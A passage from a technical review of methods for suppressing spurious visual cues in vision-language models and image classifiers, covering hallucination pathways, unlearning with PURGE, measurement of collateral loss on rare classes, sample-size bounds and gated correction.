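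The loss in LLaVA has the same explanation. Its hallucination pathway contains 30 components, almost half of the language model, and many of them evidently also help the model recognise objects that are there. In a test of 400 questions, scaling all 30 prevented about 7 hallucinations but made the model miss about 43 more objects. The net loss of 36 correct answers accounts for the 9.0-point drop in accuracy.

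Liu and colleagues then ranked the components by how strongly their effects differed between hallucinations and correct answers, and scaled only the top k. With the top ten, accuracy stayed at 88.5%. With the top twenty, it fell to 84.0% and the hallucination rate was no lower than with ten, so scaling the weaker components mostly hurt recognition. The researchers conclude that a compact core drives the hallucinations. The evidence is weak, because a fall in the hallucination rate from 5.0% to 3.0% is only about four answers, and the model also missed about four more objects. Scaling only the top three or five raised the hallucination rate to 6.5%.

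The selection finds components that matter. When the researchers scaled random components instead, hallucinations increased slightly on average. When they set the grounding pathway to zero, accuracy fell to 50–51% in all five models. But these controls don't rule out that the hallucination pathway mainly biases the model toward answering "yes". A useful comparison would be to reduce that bias without changing the network, by requiring a higher score for "yes".

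When the model hallucinated, restoring the grounding pathway's components usually pushed it towards the wrong answer. These components seem to carry whatever answer the model is about to give, whether or not the image supports it, so strengthening them would not necessarily correct the model's mistakes.

Projecting out a single direction, as P-ClArC does in image classifiers, worked less well here. When Liu and colleagues tried removing the average difference between hallucinated and correct answers from the same components, hallucinations did not decrease in any of the three models tested. Across the five models, the strongest direction accounted for only 45% to 69% of the variation in the hallucination signal.

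### When the usual route is cut

A model that answers in text produces its answer at the last token of the prompt. Information from the image can reach this token directly from the image tokens, or through the question tokens, which have already taken up information from the image. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) call these the direct and text-mediated pathways in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*.

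To see which route a model normally uses, they took pairs of images that have different answers to the same question. They ran the model on one image but replaced the activations of the question's tokens with those from a run on the other image. If the answer changed to match the other image, the model must have read the answer from the question's tokens. In a separate test, they blocked one route at a time and measured accuracy. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B on natural photographs.

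| Task | Answers read from the question's tokens | Accuracy change, last token can't read the image | Accuracy change, question can't read the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relate two objects | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Locate an object | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

The model normally names objects by reading the image directly, but when this route was blocked, it switched to the other route with no loss of accuracy. Salazar and colleagues also replaced the image with noise while keeping the question's activations from the original image. The model still named the object correctly in 82% of natural photographs and all of the artificial ones.

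An ablation therefore shows what a model can do without a component, which may differ from what the model does when the component is intact. An engineer who suppresses a striped hurdle on the direct route to the answer may find that the model still answers "horse", because information about the hurdle also reaches the answer through the question. The direct route may still have contributed to the original answer.

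The fallback also affects tests for collateral loss. If the model still recognises zebras after the engineer blocks one route, that ablation is safe for zebras. But two ablations that are each harmless alone may together remove every route by which stripes influence the answer, so the engineer has to test the combination that will be used.

The route also depends on what the prompt asks for. When the prompt listed the possible answers, Qwen3-VL began to name objects partly through the text-mediated route. Rephrasing the question without changing the task or the answer format had no such effect. *Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) found that the attention heads that carry image information to the question differ from those that carry it to the answer. Suppression tuned on yes-or-no questions may therefore miss the heads that matter for captions.

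Salazar and colleagues also warn that corrupting the image can activate routes that the model doesn't normally use. The dual-pathway study corrupted images with noise, so some of the components it identified may belong to such routes. The scaling results still hold, because the researchers measured them on ordinary images.

### Training a model to forget a cue

If a cue can reach the answer by several routes, engineers can try to change the model's weights so that the cue no longer leads to the answer by any of them. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a method of this kind, called PURGE. It trains the model on a retain set, which contains evidence the model should keep using, and a forget set, which contains cases where it tends to go wrong. There are three versions:

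- PURGE-D cuts objects out of photographs. The objects alone form the retain set, and the backgrounds alone form the forget set.
- PURGE-H sorts images by the model's own answers. Correct answers go into the retain set, while hallucinations and missed objects go into the forget set.
- PURGE-M sorts images by whether they show the object and its usual cue, following the procedure from *SpurLens*. If the object is a boat and the cue is water, boats without water form the retain set and water without boats forms the forget set.

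For PURGE-M, the researchers leave out training images that show both a boat and water because the evidence from the object and from its surroundings is entangled there. They also leave out images that show neither.

They used about 8,000 examples from COCO in each set. The image encoder stayed fixed. In LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen3-VL, training changed the module that passes image information to the language model, as well as small additional weights in the language model itself. The most successful training objective was negative preference optimisation, or NPO:

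$$L = \frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\underset{\text{forget}}{\mathbb{E}}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big] \;-\; \underset{\text{retain}}{\mathbb{E}}\big[\log p\big], \qquad r = \frac{p}{p_0}$$

Each 𝔼 is an average over the examples in one of the two sets. For each example, p is the probability that the model being trained gives to a particular answer, and p₀ is the probability that the original model gives to the same answer. In PURGE-M, this answer is "yes" in both sets. The first term lowers the probability of "yes" for examples with water but no boats, and the second raises it for examples with boats but no water.

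A simpler objective, gradient ascent, pushes down the logarithm of the unwanted probability with constant force, which can damage the model. With NPO, the force weakens as the probability falls:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

The force starts at λ, which the researchers set to 1. They set β to 0.1, so the force halves only when r has fallen to about 1/59,000. NPO therefore weakens very gradually in these experiments, and much of the model's protection has to come from the retain set.

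### The images left out of training

Leaving boats on water out of the retain images creates a new correlation. Water then appears only in the forget images, so the model could reduce its training loss by treating water as evidence against a boat. That would be a serious mistake, since most boats are on water.

The researchers checked all four cells on 6,332 images from COCO's training split. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LLaVA-1.6.

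| Cell | Role in PURGE-M | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object with cue | Left out | 60 | 83 |
| Object without cue | Retain | 52 | 77 |
| Cue without object | Forget | 32 | 59 |
| Neither | Left out | 45 | 70 |

Accuracy rose by 23 points on objects with their usual cue, so on average the model did not learn to treat the cue as evidence that the object was absent. Accuracy on such objects also rose in Qwen3-VL (from 70% to 87%) and in Qwen3.5 (from 61% to 72%). Unlike scaling hallucination components, PURGE-M made the models better at questions about both present and absent objects. Despite these average gains, the model could now recognise a particular kind of object less often when its usual cue is visible.

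Some of the improvement may come from extra training on this type of question rather than from forgetting a cue. With CLIP on Waterbirds, ordinary fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 77.1%, and PURGE-M raised it to 79.6%. PURGE-M had a larger advantage in average accuracy, with 90.9% compared with 81.3% after fine-tuning.

The gains are also large partly because the starting point is low. The paper reports 77.6% accuracy for the original LLaVA-1.6 on POPE's adversarial questions, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 88.5% for a version of the same model. The paper also reports only 67.2% on POPE's random questions, which should be easier. After PURGE-M, accuracy was 93.0% on the adversarial questions and 98.1% on the random ones.

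Removing context, as PURGE-D does, can make a model worse at answering questions about relations between objects. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, LLaVA's score on these questions fell from 69.6 to 57.2 with PURGE-D. Answering them requires seeing more than one object, but PURGE-D's retain set contains objects with everything around them removed. This may explain the drop, although Qwen3-VL's score on the same questions rose.

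### Corrected and broken answers

The researchers also counted how many individual answers changed after they applied PURGE-M to LLaVA-1.6, which few papers on suppression do.

| Benchmark | Questions | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SpuBench | 2,400 | 464 | 18 |
| POPE (part) | 4,000 | 940 | 12 |
| AMBER (part) | 4,000 | 1,342 | 14 |

On MM-SpuBench, the 18 broken answers are 0.75% of all questions, or 1.3% of the 1,433 answers that were right before training. According to the paper, the new errors were mainly on small, distant, heavily occluded or ambiguous objects. As with the zebra in an awkward pose, the object itself provides little evidence in such images. However, the paper's printed examples are objects the model missed both before and after training, so readers can't check this description against the broken answers.

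The count is also low because of how the benchmark selects its images. *MM-SpuBench* (2024) consists of multiple-choice questions about photographs and drawings that CLIP misclassifies. The correct class had to rank below CLIP's top three or five guesses, depending on the source of the image, but not too far down the list. This favours images with misleading cues and excludes every image that CLIP classified correctly with the help of a useful cue. LLaVA-1.6 has an image encoder based on CLIP, so the benchmark probably contains few questions that the model would start getting wrong if it lost a genuine cue.

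It is also unclear which version of the model the counts describe, because the paper gives two MM-SpuBench scores for LLaVA-1.6 after PURGE-M. A comparison of training settings lists 71.9%, but the counts of changed answers imply 78.3%, which an appendix also lists. The original model scored 59.7% in both cases.

The scores for individual cue types fit an overall score of 71.9% better than the higher figure. None of the nine types improved by more than 13.8 points, which is consistent with an overall gain of 12.2 points but hard to reconcile with one of 18.6. The higher figure may come from a separate experiment that trained the model three times on half as much data. Those runs scored 77.96%, 78.75% and 78.21%, averaging 78.31%. But the counts add up to 1,879 correct answers, which matches the average and none of the three runs. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If 71.9% is the right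 score for the main model, its net gain was about 290 correct answers, not 446, and the number of previously correct answers it got wrong is unknown.

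## How to measure the loss on rare cases

The PURGE researchers counted the answers that their training changed from correct to incorrect, which reveals losses that a change in accuracy can hide. But when the count covers a whole benchmark, a rare class can still lose nearly all its correct answers without much effect on the total.

Suppose an engineer tests a suppression on 1,000 images, ten of which show zebras with visible stripes. The suppression corrects 40 mistakes on other images but makes the model miss eight of the nine zebras it used to recognise.

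| Images | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 900 (90.0%) | 932 (93.2%) |
| The 990 others | 891 (90.0%) | 931 (94.0%) |
| The 10 zebras | 9 (90%) | 1 (10%) |

Overall accuracy improved by 3.2 points, although the model almost stopped recognising zebras. Accuracy fell by 80 points on zebras and rose by 4 on the other images, so the suppression would lower overall accuracy on any set of images with more than about 4.8% zebras.

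Worst-group accuracy would show the loss only if zebras had their own group. If the engineer divides the images into "horse" and "not a horse", each with and without stripes, the zebras share a group with the striped hurdles. The suppression corrects many mistakes on hurdles, so accuracy in that group may well go up even if the model gets more zebras wrong.

Real vision-language models can lose little accuracy overall while a small group of questions accounts for a large share of the losses. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) compared ways of making Qwen2.5-VL-3B answer "none of the above" when a question has no valid answer. Like cue suppression, this changes a working model to prevent one kind of error. On 5,626 answerable questions, one method lost 62 correct answers and corrected 41 wrong ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.37 percentage points.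 Zhang also tracked 57 questions that the model had learned to answer only in its previous round of training. These were 1% of the questions but accounted for 27% of the lost answers.

Two replacements for a model can also have nearly the same accuracy but differ greatly in how often they get wrong what the old model got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained replacements for an ImageNet classifier in several ways. Two of them had error rates of 30.3% and 30.5%. On 6.4% of images, the first was wrong and the old classifier right. For the second, this figure was only 2.4%, because its training had rewarded it for staying close to the old classifier.

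### Choosing what to divide by

For a cell g, a useful measure of collateral loss is the share of previously correct answers that break:

$$B_g = \frac{\text{images in } g \text{ that were right before and wrong after}}{\text{images in } g \text{ that were right before}}$$

In the example, this share is 8/9, or 89%, for zebras and 8/900, or 0.9%, for all images together.

Other papers use different denominators. Yan and colleagues' negative flip rate divides by all images, including those the old model already got wrong. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), which studies text models, divides by the number of errors the new model makes. The table applies all three denominators to the answers that PURGE broke in LLaVA-1.6, using the counts in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*.

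| Benchmark | Broken answers | Share of all questions | Share of answers first right | Share of errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SpuBench | 18 | 0.75% | 1.26% | 3.5% |
| POPE (part) | 12 | 0.30% | 0.41% | 6.8% |
| AMBER (part) | 14 | 0.35% | 0.72% | 1.9% |

LLaVA originally got 40% of the MM-SpuBench questions wrong. Retraining could not turn those answers from right to wrong, so including them makes the loss look smaller, which favours methods tested on weak models. POPE and AMBER have almost the same loss per question, but LLaVA started with fewer correct answers on AMBER and lost a share of them about 1.7 times as large. Dividing the loss by the retrained model's errors instead reverses the order and makes POPE look worst, mainly because the model makes few other mistakes there.

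Yan and colleagues also propose a relative version, to make datasets with different error rates comparable. It divides the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the old and new models made their mistakes independently. For the zebra cell, this gives 0.8/(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.99, which seems normal because independent mistakes would give 1. But the formula takes the new model's 90% error rate on zebras as given, and that error rate is the damage the engineer is looking for.

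### Which classes to test

To build a test, an engineer first lists the classes for which the cue is genuine. For stripes, these include zebras, tigers, barber poles and pedestrian crossings. With CLIP, the engineer can rank the sentence embeddings of many class names by how strongly they point along the direction to be removed. The list will never be complete, because users can add new classes.

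Research on diffusion models suggests that checking only a handful of unrelated classes would miss most of the damage. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen methods for making Stable Diffusion unable to draw a concept such as a horse. They then prompted each altered model for related concepts, such as a donkey, and for unrelated ones, and used CLIP to check whether each picture showed what the prompt had named.

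Neighbour preservation is the model's score after erasure on concepts related to the erased one, as a percentage of the original model's score. Control preservation is the same measure for unrelated concepts. The damage gap is the difference between the two. The table shows averages over five erased concepts for four of the methods.

| Method | Target suppressed | Neighbour preservation | Control preservation | Damage gap |
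|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 | 10.7 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 | 21.6 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 | 27.7 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 | 52.8 |

CPE removed more than a quarter of the model's ability to draw concepts related to the target but did almost no harm to unrelated ones, so a test on unrelated concepts alone would miss most of the damage. None of the thirteen methods suppressed more than 90% of the target while preserving more than 80% of the related concepts. When STEREO erased horses, it also visibly damaged pictures of donkeys and zebras.

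The damage gap should appear alongside the two scores used to calculate it, because a method that ruined every concept equally would have a gap of zero.

The researchers chose neighbours partly by hand and partly by measurement. For each target, they proposed ten plausible candidates and kept those whose average activations were closest to the target's. They also estimated κ, the share of the target's activations that overlap with those of its neighbours. With STEREO, neighbour preservation fell from 32% for castles (κ = 0.27) to 2% for dogs (κ = 0.89). They prove a lower limit on the damage:

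$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here γ is a limit on how far the activations of other concepts move on average, and ε is the highest probability that any prompt still produces the erased concept. L limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activations move. The proof assumes that erasing a concept moves all its activations by at least a minimum amount. If κ is above zero, perfect erasure must therefore disturb other concepts. But a small disturbance can leave every picture recognisable, so the theorem doesn't determine how many correct answers a model will lose.

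A test of a visual cue needs a wider set of neighbours. The engineer should test both objects that look like a horse, such as a donkey, and objects that don't resemble a horse but that the model may recognise using the same stripe feature, such as a barber pole.

### Images that played no part in the tuning

The test images must be ones the engineer did not use to find the pathway or to choose how strongly to suppress it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show why in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, an audit of robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They tried to delete one skill at a time, such as opening a drawer, from a model with ten skills. For each skill, they subtracted a multiple of the weight change that training on that skill had produced.

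Five of the ten skills could be deleted without destroying all the others. For these five, the researchers chose the strength of the subtraction using 20 starting positions, then tested the deleted skill and the nine others from 20 new positions. The robot failed at the deleted skill in every new trial. The other skills kept 52% of their original success rate on average, ranging from 4% to 78% depending on which skill was deleted.

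After two of the deletions, the other skills kept an average of 65% of their original success, but each deletion reduced at least one of these skills to zero. The audit therefore reports the worst control skill as well as the average, and a test of visual cues should likewise report the worst class as well as the average.

The audit also found that the average similarity between the skills' weight changes did not explain how well the other skills survived. The overlap in activations that the diffusion researchers measured was a better guide, at least for ranking concepts, but such measures can't replace a test. Combined suppressions again need their own test. When the audit's researchers subtracted two skills together, at reduced strength, the success rate of the control skills dropped to 10%.

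If nearly identical images are split between the tuning and test sets, the result will look better than it should. Ten photographs of one zebra at one waterhole, for example, are separate files but nearly the same image. Zhang avoids this problem by grouping images into clusters and assigning each whole cluster to training, tuning or testing.

### Filling the cells and comparing each image

The engineer then collects images for every combination of class and cue state. For the striped hurdle, the most important cells are these:

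| Cell | What a change in accuracy there means |
|---|---|
| Striped hurdle, no horse | The suppression prevents the original mistake, or fails to |
| Horse with a striped hurdle | The model needed the hurdle to recognise the horse, or didn't |
| Horse without a hurdle | The suppression affects images that don't contain the cue |
| Zebra with visible stripes | The model loses a genuine cue |
| Zebra with hidden stripes | The suppression damages other evidence for zebras, or the model no longer counts missing stripes against them |

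The engineer should include distant, partly hidden and awkwardly posed animals in the zebra cells, because evidence other than the suppressed cue is weakest in those images. A collection of only clear side views could show no loss.

Next, the engineer runs the original and the suppressed model on the same images and counts four outcomes for each cell: both models right, both wrong, only the suppressed model right (corrected), and only the original model right (broken). Comparing the models' accuracies on different sets of images would add random variation and wouldn't show which answers broke.

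Some answers can change for reasons unrelated to the cue. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an ImageNet classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their answers differed on 10.4% of the images. Retraining a model can cause this kind of variation, but switching off a pathway in a fixed network doesn't. Anyone who retrains a model to forget a cue should therefore also retrain a copy on neutral data and count how many of that copy's answers go from right to wrong.

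When an engineer switches off a pathway, the matching control is a random suppression of equal size. Matching only the number of features may not be enough, because most sparse features are inactive on any given image, and removing 50 random ones may change nothing. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a stricter control for diffusion models in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*. They try to bring back an erased concept by adding chosen values to selected sparse features. For the control, they shuffle the same values and add them to an equally large set of other features. An engineer suppressing a cue could similarly scale each random suppression until it changes the activations as much as the real one does.

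If random suppressions of this size also make the model miss most of the zebras, it was probably recognising them by such a narrow margin that almost any disturbance would have caused the loss. If the random suppressions cause no misses, the loss comes from removing the information the pathway carries. A single random draw can be unusual, so the engineer should repeat the control many times and compare the real suppression with the full range of results.

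### How many images are enough

A small cell can reveal a large loss but can't rule one out. If eight of nine zebras break, we can be 95% confident that the true breakage rate is at least 57%. If none of the nine break, the true rate could still be as high as 28% at the same confidence level.

The second figure comes from a short calculation. If each previously correct image breaks independently with probability p, the chance that none of n images breaks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

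$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Images tested, none broken | 95% upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28.3% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | just under 1.0% |

For larger samples, the bound is close to 3/n. The robot audit gives a bound of 16% for no successes in 20 trials, slightly higher than the one in the table, because it uses a two-sided interval.

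Only images that the model got right before the suppression count towards n. If the original model recognises 90% of zebras, the engineer needs about 333 zebra photographs to get 299 usable ones. The model must still get all 299 right after the suppression. If it gets one wrong, the engineer needs 473 usable images in total to bring the bound below 1%. To be 95% confident about 20 cells at once, the engineer needs 597 usable images per cell with no failures.

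Few existing datasets are this large for any one class. With ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, even a perfect result leaves a bound of 5.8%. PURGE's evaluation has 1,469 images of objects with their usual cue. If these are spread evenly over COCO's 80 classes, each class has about 18, and a perfect result would leave a bound of about 15%.

A smaller test can still detect serious damage. If suppression makes the model wrong on 20% of the zebra images it previously got right, testing 14 previously correct images gives a 95% chance of finding at least one new error. Engineers can therefore use cells with few images as a quick check and save large samples for classes where a loss of a few per cent would matter.

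Zhang gives a different kind of guarantee, for a method that replaces an answer with "none of the above" when a score falls below a threshold. The threshold is low enough that no correct answer is lost in any of 183 clusters of images. A new cluster from the same source can cause a loss only if one of its correct answers scores lower than every correct answer in those 183, which has a probability of at most 1/184, or 0.54%. On the 416 clusters in the main test, the method lost no correct answers.

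This guarantee applies to a cluster picked at random. If one cluster in 200 showed zebras, the guarantee could hold even if the method failed on every zebra. Any statistical method would need a sample of zebras to give a guarantee for them.

### What existing benchmarks cover

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built one of the broadest tests of spurious cues in vision-language models. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly in existing benchmarks. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these 194, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 percentage points.

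The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains the 124 original questions and ten synthetic versions of each. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in the sunshine, and the model wrongly answers that it is raining. None of the 15 models tested got more than 37.9% of the original questions right, which is below the 40.7% expected from random guessing.

SpuriVerse can show whether a suppression works, but it is unsuitable for measuring collateral loss because every question was chosen for a cue that misleads. A model that could no longer recognize umbrellas might well score higher, even if it then failed to detect rain in pictures where an umbrella is the best evidence.

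The researchers also tested ordinary questions from the same sources, and accuracy did fall on these. They fine-tuned two models on some of the synthetic images and tested them on cues not in the training set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and training | Original questions with misleading cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, none | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, misleading cues | 80.0 | 56.8 |
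| Llama-3.2-11B, mixed | 71.2 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, misleading cues | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mixed | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts to perform well on ordinary questions. Training on ordinary questions lowered accuracy on them by only one or two points, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the loss. Another possible explanation is that the models learned to avoid the obvious answer, because the answer that the most prominent cue suggests is always wrong in the training questions. The ordinary questions have no labels for cues, so the results can't show how much of the loss comes from images where a cue was genuine.

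Texture-suppressed tests measure whether a model can still recognise an object when its texture is removed. Park and colleagues included such a test in their experiments with artificial textures on small photographs. Classifiers trained on images whose texture matched the label only by chance got 65.9% of the texture-free images right, compared with 35.6% for those trained on images whose texture always matched. In a companion test, they blurred the object and covered it with 90% texture, and the second group of classifiers followed the texture 83.7% of the time.

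An engineer could use the same idea to separate the loss of a cue from damage to other features. Suppose the original model recognises 70% of zebras after someone has edited out their stripes, but the suppressed model recognises only 40% of ordinary zebras. Losing the stripes alone may not explain such a low figure, so the suppression has probably damaged other features too. The comparison is imperfect because a plain coat is itself evidence against a zebra. Park and colleagues' test can't measure the loss of a genuine texture cue, because the textures in its images are arbitrary overlays and no class has a texture of its own, as zebras do.

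Neither Waterbirds nor PURGE's evaluation has a rare class that depends on a cue that misleads the model about a more common class. Both include images in which the cue points to the right answer, such as waterbirds or boats on water, but these are the common cases for their classes.

*Beyond What They Say* (2026) pairs helpful and misleading cues for the same question, as a test of collateral loss must. The cues are endorsements, such as a mark in the image that recommends one of the answers. A model can ignore every endorsement without losing anything it needs, because the evidence for the right answer is still in the picture. A model that ignores a zebra's stripes, however, loses evidence it needs to identify the animal.

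Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, introduce CueDial, a benchmark that varies the share of questions on which a cue misleads from zero to one half. It draws questions from three pools:

- The cue suggests the wrong answer.
- The right answer is the same as in the first pool, but no cue misleads.
- The right answer is the opposite, and no cue misleads.

A model's expected error in each pool is fixed, so its overall error changes linearly with the share of misleading questions. The same reasoning gave the 4.8% limit for zebras. An engineer who knows the accuracy in every cell can calculate the overall effect for any mix of images. To measure collateral loss, CueDial would need a fourth pool, with questions on which the cue helps.

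### Making rare cases artificially

There may not be hundreds of suitable photographs of a rare combination, such as zebras lying down behind a fence. Engineers can use edited or generated images instead, as most of these benchmarks do, but such images have several weaknesses.

Some test images don't show what their label says. In PURGE's data, an editing program removed objects from photographs, and a separate object detector confirmed that the object was gone in only 80% of 5,000 cases. The researchers found no failures when they reviewed a sample themselves, so some of the apparent failures may be detector errors. Even a few wrong labels matter when the aim is to rule out a loss of 1%. If a horse is still partly visible in an image labeled as having no horse, a model that stops reporting it is scored as correcting a mistake when it has lost a correct answer.

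Editing an image also leaves traces that may affect the model. Mohammad and Younis tested this with placebo edits, which leave the object in place. In two models, these edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. For zebras, the engineer could run the editing program on a patch of grass and count how many answers change.

Generated images tend to be easier for models than real ones. LLaVA-1.6 got 15.3% of SpuriVerse's original questions right but 31.5% of the synthetic versions, a gap Yang and colleagues attribute to the simpler scenes in the synthetic images. An image generator asked for a zebra will probably produce a clear, typical one. Since suppression does the most harm when other evidence is weak, a test on such images would underestimate the loss.

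Finally, many versions of one photograph don't count as many independent cases. If an engineer makes m versions of each original, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for versions of the same original, then n images are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

independent ones. Thirty versions of each of ten zebra photographs make 300 images. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth only about 19, and if none of them breaks, the upper bound on the loss is about 14% instead of 1%. Artificial images are therefore better for finding a loss than for ruling one out. If a suppression breaks many edited zebras and the placebo edits break none, the engineer has good reason to hold it back, but a clean result still needs confirmation on real photographs.

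## Correcting only the images that need it

If a suppression breaks too many correct answers, an engineer can apply it to fewer images instead of giving it up. Bareeva and colleagues call this reactive correction. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on the image as usual.
2. Test a condition that indicates whether a cue needs suppressing. This test is the gate.
3. If the condition holds, run the later layers again with the cue removed. Otherwise, keep the original answer.

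R-ClArC adds a gate to the P-ClArC projection. If the gate finds several cues to remove from an image, the method projects out all their directions at once. The researchers corrected the output of the last convolutional layer, so only the small part of the network after it has to run twice.

They list five conditions that a gate could test:

- **Predicted class:** the model's first answer is a class for which the cue is misleading, such as "horse".
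- **Presence of the cue:** a separate detector finds the cue in the activations.
- **Relevance of the cue:** the cue contributed to the first answer, according to a method that divides the model's score among parts of the image or network.
- **Prediction strategy:** the image belongs to a cluster that the model classifies in an undesirable way, such as horses recognised by their hurdles.
- **Expert judgement:** a person looks at the evidence and decides.

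Bareeva and colleagues tested the class gate, the presence gate and a combination that requires both conditions. They used three image classifiers with no text component: ResNet-18, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0.

### How far the cues overlap with the classes

A gate is useful only if suppression harms images without the cue. To check for this harm, the researchers compared the directions of ten background objects with the average directions of ten classes of computer-generated birds in the FunnyBirds dataset. In EfficientNet-B0, the cosines ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, and 36 of the 100 had an absolute value of at least 0.5. Projecting out a direction with a cosine of 0.90 to a class removes 81% of that class's direction. The class in the 0.90 pair was not the one whose training images contained the object.

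In photographs of skin lesions, the direction for light reflections was also active on pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis.

### Results on artificial birds

Two tests used FunnyBirds. In the backdoor test, a network had to tell two classes of bird apart. A third of the class 0 training images had a green box added and were labelled class 1, so the network learned to predict class 1 whenever the box was present. In the shortcut test, which had ten classes, half of the class 0 training images contained at least one of ten background objects. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images, which contain none of these cues.

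| Test and network | Original | Every image corrected | Class gate | Presence gate | Both gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, ResNet-18 | 98.8 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Backdoor, VGG16 | 98.8 | 59.9 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 98.8 |
| Backdoor, EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 | 91.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Shortcuts, ResNet-18 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Shortcuts, VGG16 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
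| Shortcuts, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 | 10.7 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 83.4 |

With both gates, clean accuracy stayed within about three points of the original in every case. Correcting every image worked very badly in the shortcut test, where the correction removed ten directions at once.

The next table shows accuracy on the backdoor images that contain the green box, where the correction is supposed to help.

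| Network | Original | Every image corrected | Class gate | Presence gate | Both gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| VGG16 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 3.0 | 27.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

Only ResNet-18 improved, but its perfect score is misleading. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 67 clean birds of class 0, 100 clean birds of class 1, and 33 birds of class 0 next to a box. A network that always answers "class 0" would get 67 of the 167 clean images right (40.1%) and all 33 images with a box. Correcting every image therefore seems to have made ResNet-18 answer "class 0" for every bird.

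The class gate didn't prevent this because it acts on images that the network assigns to class 1. These include all the clean images of class 1 birds that the network recognised, and their activations overlap with the direction of the box. The presence gate left most of these clean images uncorrected and still corrected the images that contain a box.

Even this result may look better than it is, because the test contained no class 1 birds next to a box. The correction caused clean class 1 birds to be classified as class 0, so it would probably do the same to those with a box. The gated network may have learned to associate the box with class 0 instead of class 1.

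In VGG16, the correction pushed images in the wrong direction, towards class 1. The class gate acted only on images already assigned to class 1, so it changed no scores and left the backdoor in place. Yet the share of the network's heatmap that fell on the box dropped from 22.7% to 11.3%. A heatmap shifting away from the cue is therefore weak evidence that the model's answers have improved.

In the shortcut test, every image with the background objects showed class 0, so the objects supported the right answer. EfficientNet-B0 classified 97.0% of these images correctly before suppression and at most 1.5% afterward, with or without a gate. The gates protected images without the cue, but not these. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that correcting only images with the cue can still damage valid features in those images.

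### Results on medical images

The researchers also used ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in eight classes. They suppressed three naturally occurring cues: band-aids, skin markers and light reflections. For a second test, they pasted a reflection onto every image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Images and network | Original | Every image corrected | Class gate | Presence gate | Both gates |
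|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Clean, VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Clean, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| Reflection, ResNet-18 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| Reflection, VGG16 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| Reflection, EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

Accuracy understates the damage to rare diagnoses. The paper also reports the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's images that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class. The published scores are consistent with an average that weights every class equally. When EfficientNet-B0 corrected every clean image, its F1 score fell from 82.0% to 8.5%, although its accuracy was still 51.5%. A model that gave every patient the most common diagnosis would get the same F1 score.

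With VGG16, correcting every image gave higher accuracy than any gate when all images had a reflection, since there were no clean images to protect. But the F1 score was lower than with the class gate (24.3% compared with 32.1%), so the higher accuracy probably came from the common diagnoses.

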